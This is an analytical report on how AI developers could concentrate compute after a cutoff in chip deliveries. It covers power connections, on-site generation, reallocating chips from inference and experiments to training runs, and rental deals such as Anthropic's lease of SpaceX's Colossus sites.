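Electricity reaches a large site over high-voltage transmission lines. Transformers in a nearby substation lower the voltage, and the site's own equipment distributes the power to the cooling systems and the racks. Only part of this power reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.2 times its IT power (the power used by its computing hardware) if a large cloud company runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. For GB200 racks, it puts IT power at 1.74 times the power of the chips alone. On these figures, of every 100 megawatts entering a GB200 site with the higher overhead, about 71 reach the computing hardware, including about 41 that reach the chips.

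A grid connection allows a customer to draw a certain amount of power at one place. If the owner empties a site, other customers nearby can use the capacity of its lines and substation, but a site in another state cannot. Two sites in the same region may depend on the same power plants, so closing one can leave more power for the other, but the receiving site's lines and substation still have to carry the extra load. Depending on the contract, the owner may also have to keep paying for the old connection.

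Moving the transformers is rarely practical. Large ones can weigh more than 100 tonnes, their voltages have to match the new substation, and many belong to the utility. Manufacturers build new ones to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) names shortages of grid equipment as one of the constraints on new data centers.

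A site's power supply can closely match its planned size, as it does at Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first two buildings could run on an existing 200-megawatt substation while construction continued on a 1-gigawatt substation. With cooling, the site's eight buildings can draw about 1,180 megawatts, nearly all of the 1,200 megawatts that the two substations provide together. The on-site gas turbines could provide some backup, but large numbers of additional chips would need a new source of power.

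A finished data center is of little use without a grid connection. Digital Realty applied to build one in Santa Clara, California, in 2019, and six years later it was still an empty shell waiting for full power from the local utility (Fortune, 2025). Developers therefore value old factories that already have a substation. OpenAI's planned data center in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use a substation that serves a Foxconn plant, according to Epoch AI.

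### Power per H100-equivalent

How much compute a given connection can support depends on the chips. Dividing each site's IT power by its compute gives these figures, based on estimates from Epoch AI and its log of site updates:

| Site | Main chips | IT power per H100e | Compute on 1 GW of IT power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TPU v7 | 0.72 kW | 1.40 million |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200, B300 | 0.81 kW | 1.24 million |
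| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 0.84 kW | 1.18 million |
| New Carlisle | Trainium2 | 1.27 kW | 0.79 million |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 1.39 kW | 0.72 million |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Ascend 910C | 2.10 kW | 0.48 million |

When Epoch AI doesn't know how many chips a site has, it estimates the number from the site's IT power, so the ratio partly reflects Epoch AI's own assumptions. The figures for the two Colossus sites have better support. SpaceX disclosed that the first part of Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of what it called compute power. Epoch AI takes this to mean server power and adds 14 percent for other IT equipment, which gives 0.86 kilowatts per H100e. Anthropic described Colossus 1 as having more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, most of them H100s and H200s. That is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per GPU.

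H100s are a poor use of scarce power. A 1-gigawatt site full of them would have 42 percent less compute than one full of the newer chips used at Abilene. In 4-bit training, which the H100 does not support, the newer chips' compute per watt would rise from 1.7 times the H100's to at least 3.4 times. H100s are most useful at their current sites, because newer chips elsewhere can't use the electricity there.

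A developer could also move old chips out of its best site to make room for newer ones. Replacing 100 megawatts of H100s with B300s would raise the site's compute from 72,000 to about 124,000 H100e without a larger grid connection. By the same calculation, replacing New Carlisle's Trainium2s with Blackwell chips could increase its compute by 57 percent. But Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that the site relies on direct air cooling, so the owner would first have to adapt the buildings to liquid-cooled racks.

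AI data centers use only 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. But a synchronous training run keeps nearly all the chips busy at once, and the power connection has to cover that peak, so an owner can't assume it is safe to add a quarter more chips. The owner could make room for more by capping the power of every chip, which usually reduces speed by a smaller percentage than it reduces power.

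### Waiting for a larger connection

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that US connection requests above 200 megawatts took more than 55 months to process. The US grid has never connected more than about 10 gigawatts of new data center demand in a single year, according to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). BloombergNEF estimates that the largest cloud companies need 5.3 years to develop a data center, including three years before construction begins, and that other developers need 8.4 years. Extending an existing site should be faster, since the owner already has the land and a relationship with the utility.

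Regulators want to shorten the process. In June 2026, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) said the agency would dictate solutions if regional grid operators did not fix their rules for large customers (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). In November, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, proposed reviewing large customers and new power plants together within one year (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Even with a one-year review, the utility would need time to build any new lines and substations.

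A cutoff would probably shorten the queue, because developers who could not get chips would have little reason to stay in it. But it could make utilities more cautious. Some already hesitate to build for a single very large customer, because they could be left with the cost if AI demand fell or the customer went bankrupt. A halt in chip deliveries would make that risk look more serious.

### Generating power on site

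SpaceXAI avoided much of the wait at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Workers began clearing land in late February 2025, and the site had 239 megawatts of IT power by mid-October and 946 megawatts by mid-June 2026. Few other developers have built so much so quickly. In March 2026, data centers worldwide had only 2 gigawatts of on-site gas generation in operation and about 114 gigawatts in planning, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

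Turbines are also scarce. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes a seven-year wait for combined-cycle turbines, the efficient type that large power plants use. Crusoe, which is building Abilene, instead bought turbines derived from aircraft engines, but lead times for those soon grew as well. Vantage, another OpenAI partner, ordered more than 670 piston engines with a total capacity of 2.58 gigawatts.

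Vantage's engines average about 3.9 megawatts each. With an overhead factor of 1.4 for cooling and other losses, 100,000 H100e of Blackwell chips would need about 30 such engines, and 100,000 H100s about 50, before allowing for spares. The site would also need an air-quality permit and enough gas. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that generating gigawatts off the grid requires a large pipeline, and it knew of no AI data center with plans for more than one gigawatt. Vantage's order is for more than two gigawatts.

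Small generators are the easiest part of the power supply to move to the site where chips are being pooled. OpenAI's partners have considered mounting turbines on truck trailers. After a cutoff, a company with generators on order for a site that will never receive chips could send them to the site it wants to enlarge. An export ban on AI chips would not stop deliveries of generators or transformers.

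### Cutting demand at peak times

Utilities build the grid to meet peak demand, so much of its capacity is unused at other times. According to Epoch AI, Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that existing US capacity could supply another 76 gigawatts of data centers if those data centers reduced their power use for 22 hours a year. That is almost four times the 20.4 gigawatts that the 99 AI data centers on Epoch AI's list could draw, including cooling.

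One site would lose less than 1 percent of its time to the interruptions, even if all 22 hours fell within a hundred-day run. Five sites in different regions could have their cuts on different days. If the whole run stopped whenever any one site was interrupted, it could lose up to 110 hours, or almost 5 percent of its time.

The 76 gigawatts are spread across the country, so a single site could use only a small part of them. When Epoch AI searched for US gas plants with spare capacity, the best location had about 800 megawatts. That could supply 570 to 670 megawatts of computing hardware if the whole site draws 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as the hardware alone.

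The rules for interruptible power are also unsettled. FERC has approved interruptible service for large customers of SPP, a grid operator in the central United States, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. But in October 2026 it rejected most of a plan by PJM, another grid operator, to curtail large customers that had no matching new generation. Howland reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) that the commission thought the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory.

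### New halls without chips

Construction totals are a poor guide to how many new halls would have power and cooling but no accelerators after a cutoff. *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (Steele, 2026) counts 66 gigawatts under construction in North America. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) counts 7.5 gigawatts, but covers only eight established markets. Both totals include buildings that are far from finished, and most tenants who signed leases in mid-2026 expected to move in during 2028.

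Recent openings allow a rough estimate of how much capacity is close to completion. From October 19 to November 5, 2026, seven sites on Epoch AI's list added 752 megawatts of IT power. At that pace, the listed sites would add 3.8 gigawatts per quarter. They contain roughly 46 percent of the world's running AI compute, so the worldwide total might be about 8 gigawatts per quarter. The period is short, and some opening dates are estimates.

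Chips already sold would fill the first of these halls. The 10 million H100e that were sold but not yet running in November 2026 would need a little over 8 gigawatts at the efficiency of Blackwell chips, about as much capacity as builders add in one quarter. Empty halls would therefore appear mainly from the second quarter after the last delivery. If builders stayed on schedule, about 8 gigawatts could be powered and empty by the end of that quarter. Delays would reduce this total, and Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could be late. Some owners would also reduce it by stopping construction once they knew that no chips were coming.

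Even half of that, 4 gigawatts, would nearly match what the five largest sites have now. But the empty halls would be scattered over many places, and moving chips into them would not add to the world's compute, because every chip would come from a site where it already had power. The move would help only where it let more chips share one fast network.

Colossus 2 has one of the most useful halls for this purpose, its third building. In August, Epoch AI expected the building to bring the site's IT power to 1,531 megawatts in early 2027, 285 megawatts more than the site had in November. Colossus 1, in the same city, had 200,000 H100s and H200s on 278 megawatts in early 2025. Moving that many into the new building would use nearly all of its power and enlarge Colossus 2 by 14 percent, compared with 23 percent for Blackwell chips using the same power.

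Most other very large expansions will finish later. Epoch AI expects four of the five largest planned sites to reach full size only in 2028 (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). Their owners are also designing new halls for chips that a cutoff might keep them from getting. New Carlisle's next 14 buildings are for Amazon's Trainium3, and the QTS site in Cedar Rapids is for a mix of B300s and Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation. Relocated Blackwell racks would suit liquid-cooled halls better than H100 servers would.

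A developer might also have to negotiate for the space, because customers had already committed to 95 percent of the capacity that Steele counted. But a tenant paying rent for a hall it cannot fill would have good reason to sublet it.

### Power swings during training

In a synchronous run, all the chips compute and wait for data at the same time, so their power use rises and falls together. For example, the chips in a cluster with 1 gigawatt of IT power might draw about 575 megawatts at full load. If their power halves for 0.3 seconds while they synchronize, the site's demand drops by almost 290 megawatts and then jumps back. Swings like this every six seconds can disturb the grid's voltage and frequency and stress generators.

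Epoch AI describes training loads as fairly predictable compared with inference and research, which is reasonable for demand over hours. But demand also swings within a training step, and an operator has to manage those swings at the site.

Each dip in the example involves only 24 kilowatt-hours of energy. Capacitors in the servers' power supplies or batteries at the site can smooth these dips if they can charge and discharge fast enough. Operators can also limit how quickly the chips raise their power use, or have waiting chips run meaningless calculations, which keeps demand steady but wastes electricity. Exchanging data while the chips are still computing also makes the swings smaller.

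A crash is harder to smooth than a brief pause. If the same drop in power use lasted ten minutes while the run restarted, batteries covering all of it would absorb 48 megawatt-hours, 2,000 times as much energy. In practice, they would only need to cover the time power plants take to adjust. Sites that generate their own power need such a buffer most, because a small power system has fewer other customers and generators to absorb a sudden change. Colossus 2 has a large battery facility, which may serve this purpose.

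Adding chips to one site increases the swings in power demand on its local grid. If the same chips are spread across several regions, each grid has to handle only part of the swing.

### One larger site or several linked sites

Suppose a developer has two sites with 500 megawatts of IT power each. Moving all the chips to one site would require another 500 megawatts there, or 600 to 700 megawatts with cooling, and would leave the other site's power connection unused. Linking the sites might slow the run by 5 percent, equivalent to leaving 50 megawatts of chips unused. For most developers, accepting that loss would be much easier than securing the extra power at one site.

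The difference is greater for larger pools. Ignoring ownership, pooling the five largest sites' chips at Colossus 2 would require another 3.2 gigawatts of IT power, or about 4 gigawatts with cooling. That is 40 percent of the most data center capacity the US grid has ever connected in one year. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, should reach only 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

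EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by the power industry's research institute with Epoch AI, also describes training across several sites as a possible way around local power limits. Epoch AI expected companies to prefer large campuses for new chips, but after a cutoff, the chips would already be running at separate sites with their own power, so a developer would have reason to link them much sooner.

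## Competition from inference for the same chips

A developer with 2 million H100e could triple the size of its largest training run, without taking any chips away from users, by moving half of its experiment chips to the run while it lasts. If it also moved a quarter of the chips that serve users, the run would be 4.25 times its original size. Both figures assume that half of the fleet serves users, and that a fifth of the rest is already used for the run and the remainder for experiments.

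### What a chip-hour is worth

A developer can use its chips to serve users, run experiments, or do the final training run that produces a model for release. Serving users earns revenue immediately. Experiments include small trial runs, testing new methods, generating synthetic training data, and training models the company never releases. Once new chips stop arriving, the developer can give more chip time to one of these uses only by taking it from another.

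The developer should keep moving chips from inference to the final run until

value of one more chip in the run = revenue the chip would earn from users + customer goodwill lost

The left side falls as the run grows, because each doubling of compute improves a model by roughly the same amount, and each doubling takes twice as many chips as the last. If every doubling is worth the same sum, the best size for the run is

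number of chips = value of a doubling ÷ (0.69 × what one chip would otherwise earn during the run)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much revenue a chip brings in when it serves customers. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the same period. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the share of compute spending that went to serving customers at less than a third, or under $3 billion. Each dollar spent on serving compute brought in more than $5 of revenue. If Anthropic paid $2 per H100e-hour, its serving chips brought in more than $10 per H100e-hour.

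If a chip's inference is worth $10 an hour, the developer gives up $24,000 by putting that chip in a hundred-day training run. If doubling the run's compute were worth $10 billion to the developer, the best size would be about 600,000 H100e. If each chip-hour also cost $5 in lost goodwill, the best size would be 400,000. Serving fewer users saves the developer little on rent, because it usually has to pay for the chips however it uses them.

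Moving the first few chips from inference to training would lose less than the average revenue per chip, because a developer would start by cutting the least profitable work, for example by tightening limits for free users or answering them more slowly. Losing business customers would be more expensive. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic in the past year. Existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so driving them away would lose future growth as well as current sales.

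### How labs divide their chips

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, it spent about $5 billion on research and training and $1.8 billion on inference, so research and training made up almost three quarters of the total. The 2024 figures come partly from projections that OpenAI showed investors.

Anthropic has kept a larger share of its compute for research. Most of its compute spending went to research and training in 2025, and Downing found the same for the first half of 2026. The company's revenue grew more than tenfold over the year to September 2026, so even very fast sales growth does not necessarily push research below half of compute spending.

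Only a small part of research spending pays for final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they went public:

| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
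| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Excluding that family of video models, it would be about 12 percent. All three shares are also shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

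A year's spending also understates how many chips a run occupies while it is under way. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in the middle of 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 H100e to almost 390,000 that year. If the fleet grew steadily, it had reached roughly 200,000 H100e by mid-2024, and the run used between a fifth and a half of that.

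The share may have fallen since. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's fleet had kept growing. Epoch AI concluded that available compute had grown relative to the size of training runs, which left room for much larger runs later.

### Enlarging one run from a fixed fleet

In the example, 1 million H100e serve users, 800,000 run experiments and 200,000 are used for the final training run. Halving the experiments frees 400,000, which brings the final run to 600,000, three times its original size. Releasing a quarter of the inference chips adds 250,000, for a total of 850,000. At the former growth rate, both steps together would make up for about a year without new chips.

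The gain depends mostly on how large the run was to begin with:

| Final run's initial share of research chips | Initial size (H100e) | After halving experiments | After also releasing a quarter of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 550,000 (5.5 times) | 800,000 (8 times) |
| 20% | 200,000 | 600,000 (3 times) | 850,000 (4.25 times) |
| 40% | 400,000 | 700,000 (1.75 times) | 950,000 (2.4 times) |

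The enlarged run ends up at a similar size in all three cases, so a developer that already devotes much of its research fleet to one run has less to gain. The table also leaves out the speed lost to slow links and mixed hardware, and it assumes the freed chips are at sites the developer can connect.

Experiments are the natural first source of chips, because cutting them loses no revenue and breaks no promise to a customer, and many can stop and resume later. Freeing the same 400,000 chips from inference would mean cutting the developer's service by 40 percent. Halving experiments for a hundred days takes away only 14 percent of a year's experimental compute, though a nine-month training run would raise that to about 38 percent.

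However, some experiments are hard to cut. Developers use trial runs to find mistakes before they commit hundreds of thousands of chips to one design, and these trials matter more as the final run gets larger. The final run may also need synthetic data that the research chips generate. Once hardware stops improving, progress depends more on better methods, which developers find through experiments.

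AI systems that do research could further raise the value of experiments. Anthropic wrote in its amended share prospectus that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If it does, research agents would need some chips for inference and others to test their ideas, and both uses would compete with the final training run for chips.

Pooling chips for a larger training run can also increase the compute needed for inference. Under the usual rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data, a run with three times the compute produces a model with about 1.7 times as many parameters. Each token then takes about 1.7 times as much compute, so the same inference chips can serve only about 58 percent as many tokens. The developer can avoid much of this increase by training a smaller model on more text, though the model's quality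 will be somewhat lower.

### Which chips suit which work

Memory speed matters so much for generating text because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for every new token, whereas training depends mainly on calculation speed. Older chips are often less far behind in memory speed. The table compares four Nvidia chips by the company's specifications, with the A100 training in 16 bits and the others in 8:

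| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | Memory speed relative to GB200 | Training speed relative to GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 25% | 6% |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 42% | 40% |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 60% | 40% |
| GB200 | 186 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 100% | 100% |

A developer can therefore gain training capacity by moving inference to older chips and training on the newer ones. Suppose 40,000 GB200s, or about 100,000 H100e, are serving users while 67,000 H200s are training. The two groups have the same total memory bandwidth, so if the developer swaps their roles, users get about as much text as before, while training capacity rises from 67,000 to 100,000 H100e. With 4-bit training, which only the newer chips support, it would triple instead.

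The same trade with H100s gains almost nothing in 8-bit training, because matching the GB200s' memory speed takes 96,000 H100s. The trade would still roughly double training capacity in 4 bits. It could also leave the training run with a single type of chip, which would avoid much of the loss from mixing generations.

Small, scattered clusters can take over inference from a large site, whose chips can then join the training run without being moved. Most requests need at most a few servers or racks, so inference does not require a fast network across a whole site. A delay of about 20 milliseconds between distant cities also matters little when an answer takes several seconds.

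SpaceX's fleet already shows a similar division. Anthropic's rented chips at Colossus 1 are mostly H100-generation, with only 30,000 Blackwells, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Techopedia quoted Tom Brown of Anthropic as saying the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus". At first, SpaceX kept most of the newer chips at Colossus 2 for its own lab, though the rental deal may have had more to do with money than with matching chips to workloads.

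A model with 600 billion parameters takes up 600 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter. An H100 server has 640 gigabytes, which leaves 40 for users' conversations. An H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 528, so it can handle about 13 times as many conversations of the same length at once. A 5-trillion-parameter model would need eight H100 servers for its parameters alone, but it fits easily in one NVL72 rack. The oldest chips are therefore best used for smaller models.

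A server can process many conversations together and read the parameters once for all of them. This produces more text in total but slows each answer. Older chips have to use smaller groups to answer as quickly as newer ones, which makes them less efficient. They suit work that can wait, such as summarizing a company's documents overnight. Older chips also take longer to read a long document in a request, because reading the prompt depends on calculation speed. A developer can have newer chips read prompts and older ones write the answers, but the intermediate results then have to pass between them.

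### Chips that are idle at night

A company needs enough inference chips for its busiest hours, so some are idle at other times. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use count all the capacity available to a lab, including chips that are sometimes idle.

If a third of the 1 million inference chips in the example were free for eight hours every night, they would provide as much computing time as 110,000 chips running continuously. That would enlarge the original 200,000-chip run by just over half without degrading the service during the day. Ordinary synchronous training would have to reorganize the whole run twice a day as these chips came and went. Decoupled DiLoCo would handle these changes more easily. Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, expects such methods to supplement the largest training clusters but not replace them.

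Training also takes much more memory than inference. With a common optimizer, it needs about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one byte for serving a model in 8 bits. A full training copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 1,000 H100s, leaving no room for intermediate results. Borrowed chips at smaller sites could instead generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which is close to the inference they normally run.

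Chips may sit idle less than daily traffic suggests. Companies already fill some of the quiet hours with discounted requests that can wait, and AI agents run through the night. After a cutoff, developers would have more reason to raise daytime prices and move flexible work to quiet hours. This would help them serve more customers with the same chips, but it would leave less idle time for training.

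### Contracts that limit reallocation

A lab cannot redirect every chip that runs its models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and the labs may have no control over the chips used for this. Epoch AI estimates that counting or excluding these chips changes a lab's total by 10 to 25 percent. Cloud companies such as Google also could not simply take back chips that outside customers had reserved.

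The length of a lab's contracts would also matter. SemiAnalysis says five-year terms are typical for large deals, but either side can end Anthropic's Colossus agreements with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. That was about half of its total spending on compute and infrastructure, which Josh You puts at nearly $10 billion in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. After a cutoff, the owners of those chips could raise their prices or keep the chips for themselves. A lab that depended on them might have to shrink its training run to keep serving its customers.

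### Would training keep its chips?

A cutoff would probably make inference more profitable, because prices would rise if demand kept growing while the number of chips did not. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year, even with record deliveries. Competition has so far held down what customers pay. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Developers would have little reason to offer such discounts if they could sell all their capacity at full price.

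If the revenue from an inference chip doubled from $10 to $20 an hour, the best size for the run in the earlier example would fall from 600,000 to 300,000 chips. Labs that lose money would feel the most pressure to move chips to inference. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) also gives a forecast of $40 billion in cash burn for the following year. If investors lost confidence after a cutoff, moving chips from research to paying customers would be one of the quickest ways for OpenAI to reduce its losses.

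SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs, probably Blackwells, for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the price of multi-year contracts in August 2025. At that price, a company that used 200,000 H100e for a hundred-day training run would give up $2.2 billion in rent.

However, prices might not rise immediately. The Information has also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If new supply stopped during such a surplus, there would be spare chips for training until demand caught up.

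Competition between developers could keep chips in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A developer with this view would see cutting research to serve more users as a threat to its future revenue. A new model might also stay competitive for longer after a cutoff, because rivals could not overtake it with new hardware, and this would make a larger training run more valuable.

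Anthropic's spending supports this argument. In the third quarter, the company paid a high price for short-term compute. It could have moved chips from research to inference instead, so it presumably thought the research was worth at least as much as the extra rent. But it expected to replace the expensive chips with cheaper long-term capacity, which might never become available after a cutoff.

Scarcity would also weaken competition. When every chip has a paying user, a lab with the second-best model can still sell all its capacity, although at a lower price per token, so it could fall behind without losing most of its business, at least for a while. Even a lab that protects its research budget might spend it on experiments instead of a larger training run.

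A government could shift chips from inference to training by paying for a training run or directing chips to it. In the marginal rule, the value of each chip in the run would then include its value to the state. But a government might care just as much about keeping existing models available to its army, hospitals or industry, and so leave chips on inference.

In the first year, a leading developer would therefore probably take chips from experiments and try to leave its service intact. It would need much more confidence in the next model to take a quarter of its inference chips as well. That decision would become harder the longer the cutoff lasted, because each inference chip would probably earn more revenue.

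## Who could combine fleets with different owners

The quickest way to combine chips from different owners is to rent them. In May 2026, Anthropic rented SpaceXAI's entire Colossus 1 site, and it was probably using the 276,000 H100e there within a month. A merger would take much longer. A US government order could be quick, but it is unclear whether the law allows the government to reassign chips that companies have already installed.

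| Route | Who must agree | Likely time until the chips are available | Chips and sites that come with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own fleet | Management, sometimes lenders or co-owners | Days to weeks for chips in internal use | One owner's mix, such as Google's TPUs at many medium-sized sites |
| Rental | The owner and any tenant who has to leave | About a month if the chips are free, three months or more if not | Whatever the owner can spare, often a whole building |
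| Merger or joint venture | Both companies, their investors and competition authorities | Months to more than a year | Both fleets, including rented chips if the landlords consent |
| State direction | The government, and the courts if a company sues | Weeks on paper, longer if challenged | Potentially any chips within the country |

### One company's own fleet

A company that owns its chips and uses them itself needs the fewest permissions to combine them. Meta is the clearest example. It owned roughly 10 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and it has no cloud business, so it could reassign its chips without breaking contracts with outside customers. Google owns far more, but much of its compute serves cloud customers.

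Even an owner may not have full control of its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that developers or outside investors own part of some data centers, including some of xAI's, and that other sites serve as collateral for loans. Lenders would probably want a say before a company moved their collateral to another state, but would have less reason to object if the chips stayed in place and joined a training run over fiber. Companies also sublet some chips. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers.

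### The rental of Colossus 1

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, published on May 6, said the company would get the site's whole capacity "within the month". Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits the same day. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by June 1. Physically moving even a third as much compute would probably take one to six months. The transfer could be quick because the chips were already running and SpaceXAI was shifting its own training to Colossus 2, as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports.

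The deal also covered part of Colossus 2. Fortune (2026) put the total at about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month. If the roughly 95,000 GPUs outside Colossus 1 were Blackwells, Anthropic was renting about 510,000 H100e at $3.30 per H100e-hour. The rented capacity equals more than two fifths of all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

The contract was originally worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By late September its ceiling was $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic's October prospectus put the ceiling at $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026).

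Neither company has published how many chips the larger deal covers. $3.1 billion a month would rent almost 1.3 million H100e at the June price, or a little over 900,000 at the higher price that Google pays SpaceX. The two Colossus sites held 1.75 million H100e in November, so Anthropic may soon be using between half and three quarters of that.

Anthropic obtained these chips mainly to serve users. They could free other chips for training, but nobody has reported a training run that combines them with Anthropic's Trainium chips or TPUs. Anthropic has software that took years to build and assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). But sending separate jobs to different chips is much easier than training one model on all of them.

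### What SpaceXAI gave up

Colossus 1 held almost half of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025. The company kept training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison.

SpaceX's prospectus presented the rental as a way to earn money from unused capacity. Bloomberg reported another reason, which Constantin (2026) summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceX had tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away and had run into network delays. Old networking equipment and a mix of chip generations made the problem worse.

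If the report is right, this is a rare public example of a developer trying to pool existing sites and giving up. Distance alone probably wasn't the cause, since Nvidia has trained a model across sites about 1,000 kilometers apart. The equipment, the software or the way SpaceX divided the model must have mattered more.

The mix of chips is also only a partial explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* says the site could not be used to train Grok. But most of its chips are H100s and H200s, which have the same peak speed, and in February 2025 xAI reported running jobs there on more than 150,000 GPUs. The site could evidently support very large jobs by itself, even if it was poorly suited to being combined with newer sites.

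SpaceX has since rented out much more. Besides its deal with Google, it has one with the startup Reflection AI, which pays $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). If SpaceX fully delivered all three contracts from the hardware in place in November, SpaceXAI would keep only about 10 to 30 percent of the compute at the two sites. But some of Anthropic's capacity will probably come from chips that SpaceX is still installing.

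SpaceX has its own frontier lab, but it was willing to rent out a large part of its fleet even while it could still buy new chips. By late November, renting out compute brought in more than half of its revenue (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Elon Musk warned engineers that wasting GPUs could cost them their jobs. SpaceX had also laid off around 60 people who worked on its image and video generator (The Information, *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*).

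### Landlords who want the chips themselves

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. All three sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's. They are also its investors and customers, so each would lose something by cutting Anthropic off, but would have to weigh that loss against the value of the chips to its own lab.

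SpaceX has been unusually open about wanting to stay free to reassign its chips. Musk wrote that the short duration of the original deal "was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models.

The original terms let either side give 90 days' notice to end the agreements after the first three months. Under the October terms, neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest they can end is early April and the end of May, respectively (Cape Fear Advisors). If chip deliveries had stopped at the start of December 2026, Anthropic could have counted on these chips for only four to six months.

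PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The estimate was for the smaller deal and assumed that Anthropic could find replacement capacity. After a cutoff, there might be none to rent at a reasonable price.

Anthropic is leasing dedicated data centers, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years, to depend less on its competitors. These leases would help little if the chip supply stopped. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the company secures buildings and power early but waits to order chips until it knows what it needs. If supply stopped before it ordered, it could be left with powered data centers and no chips. About $213.8 billion of its commitments are also conditional or can still be terminated, and nearly all of that is due after September 2027.

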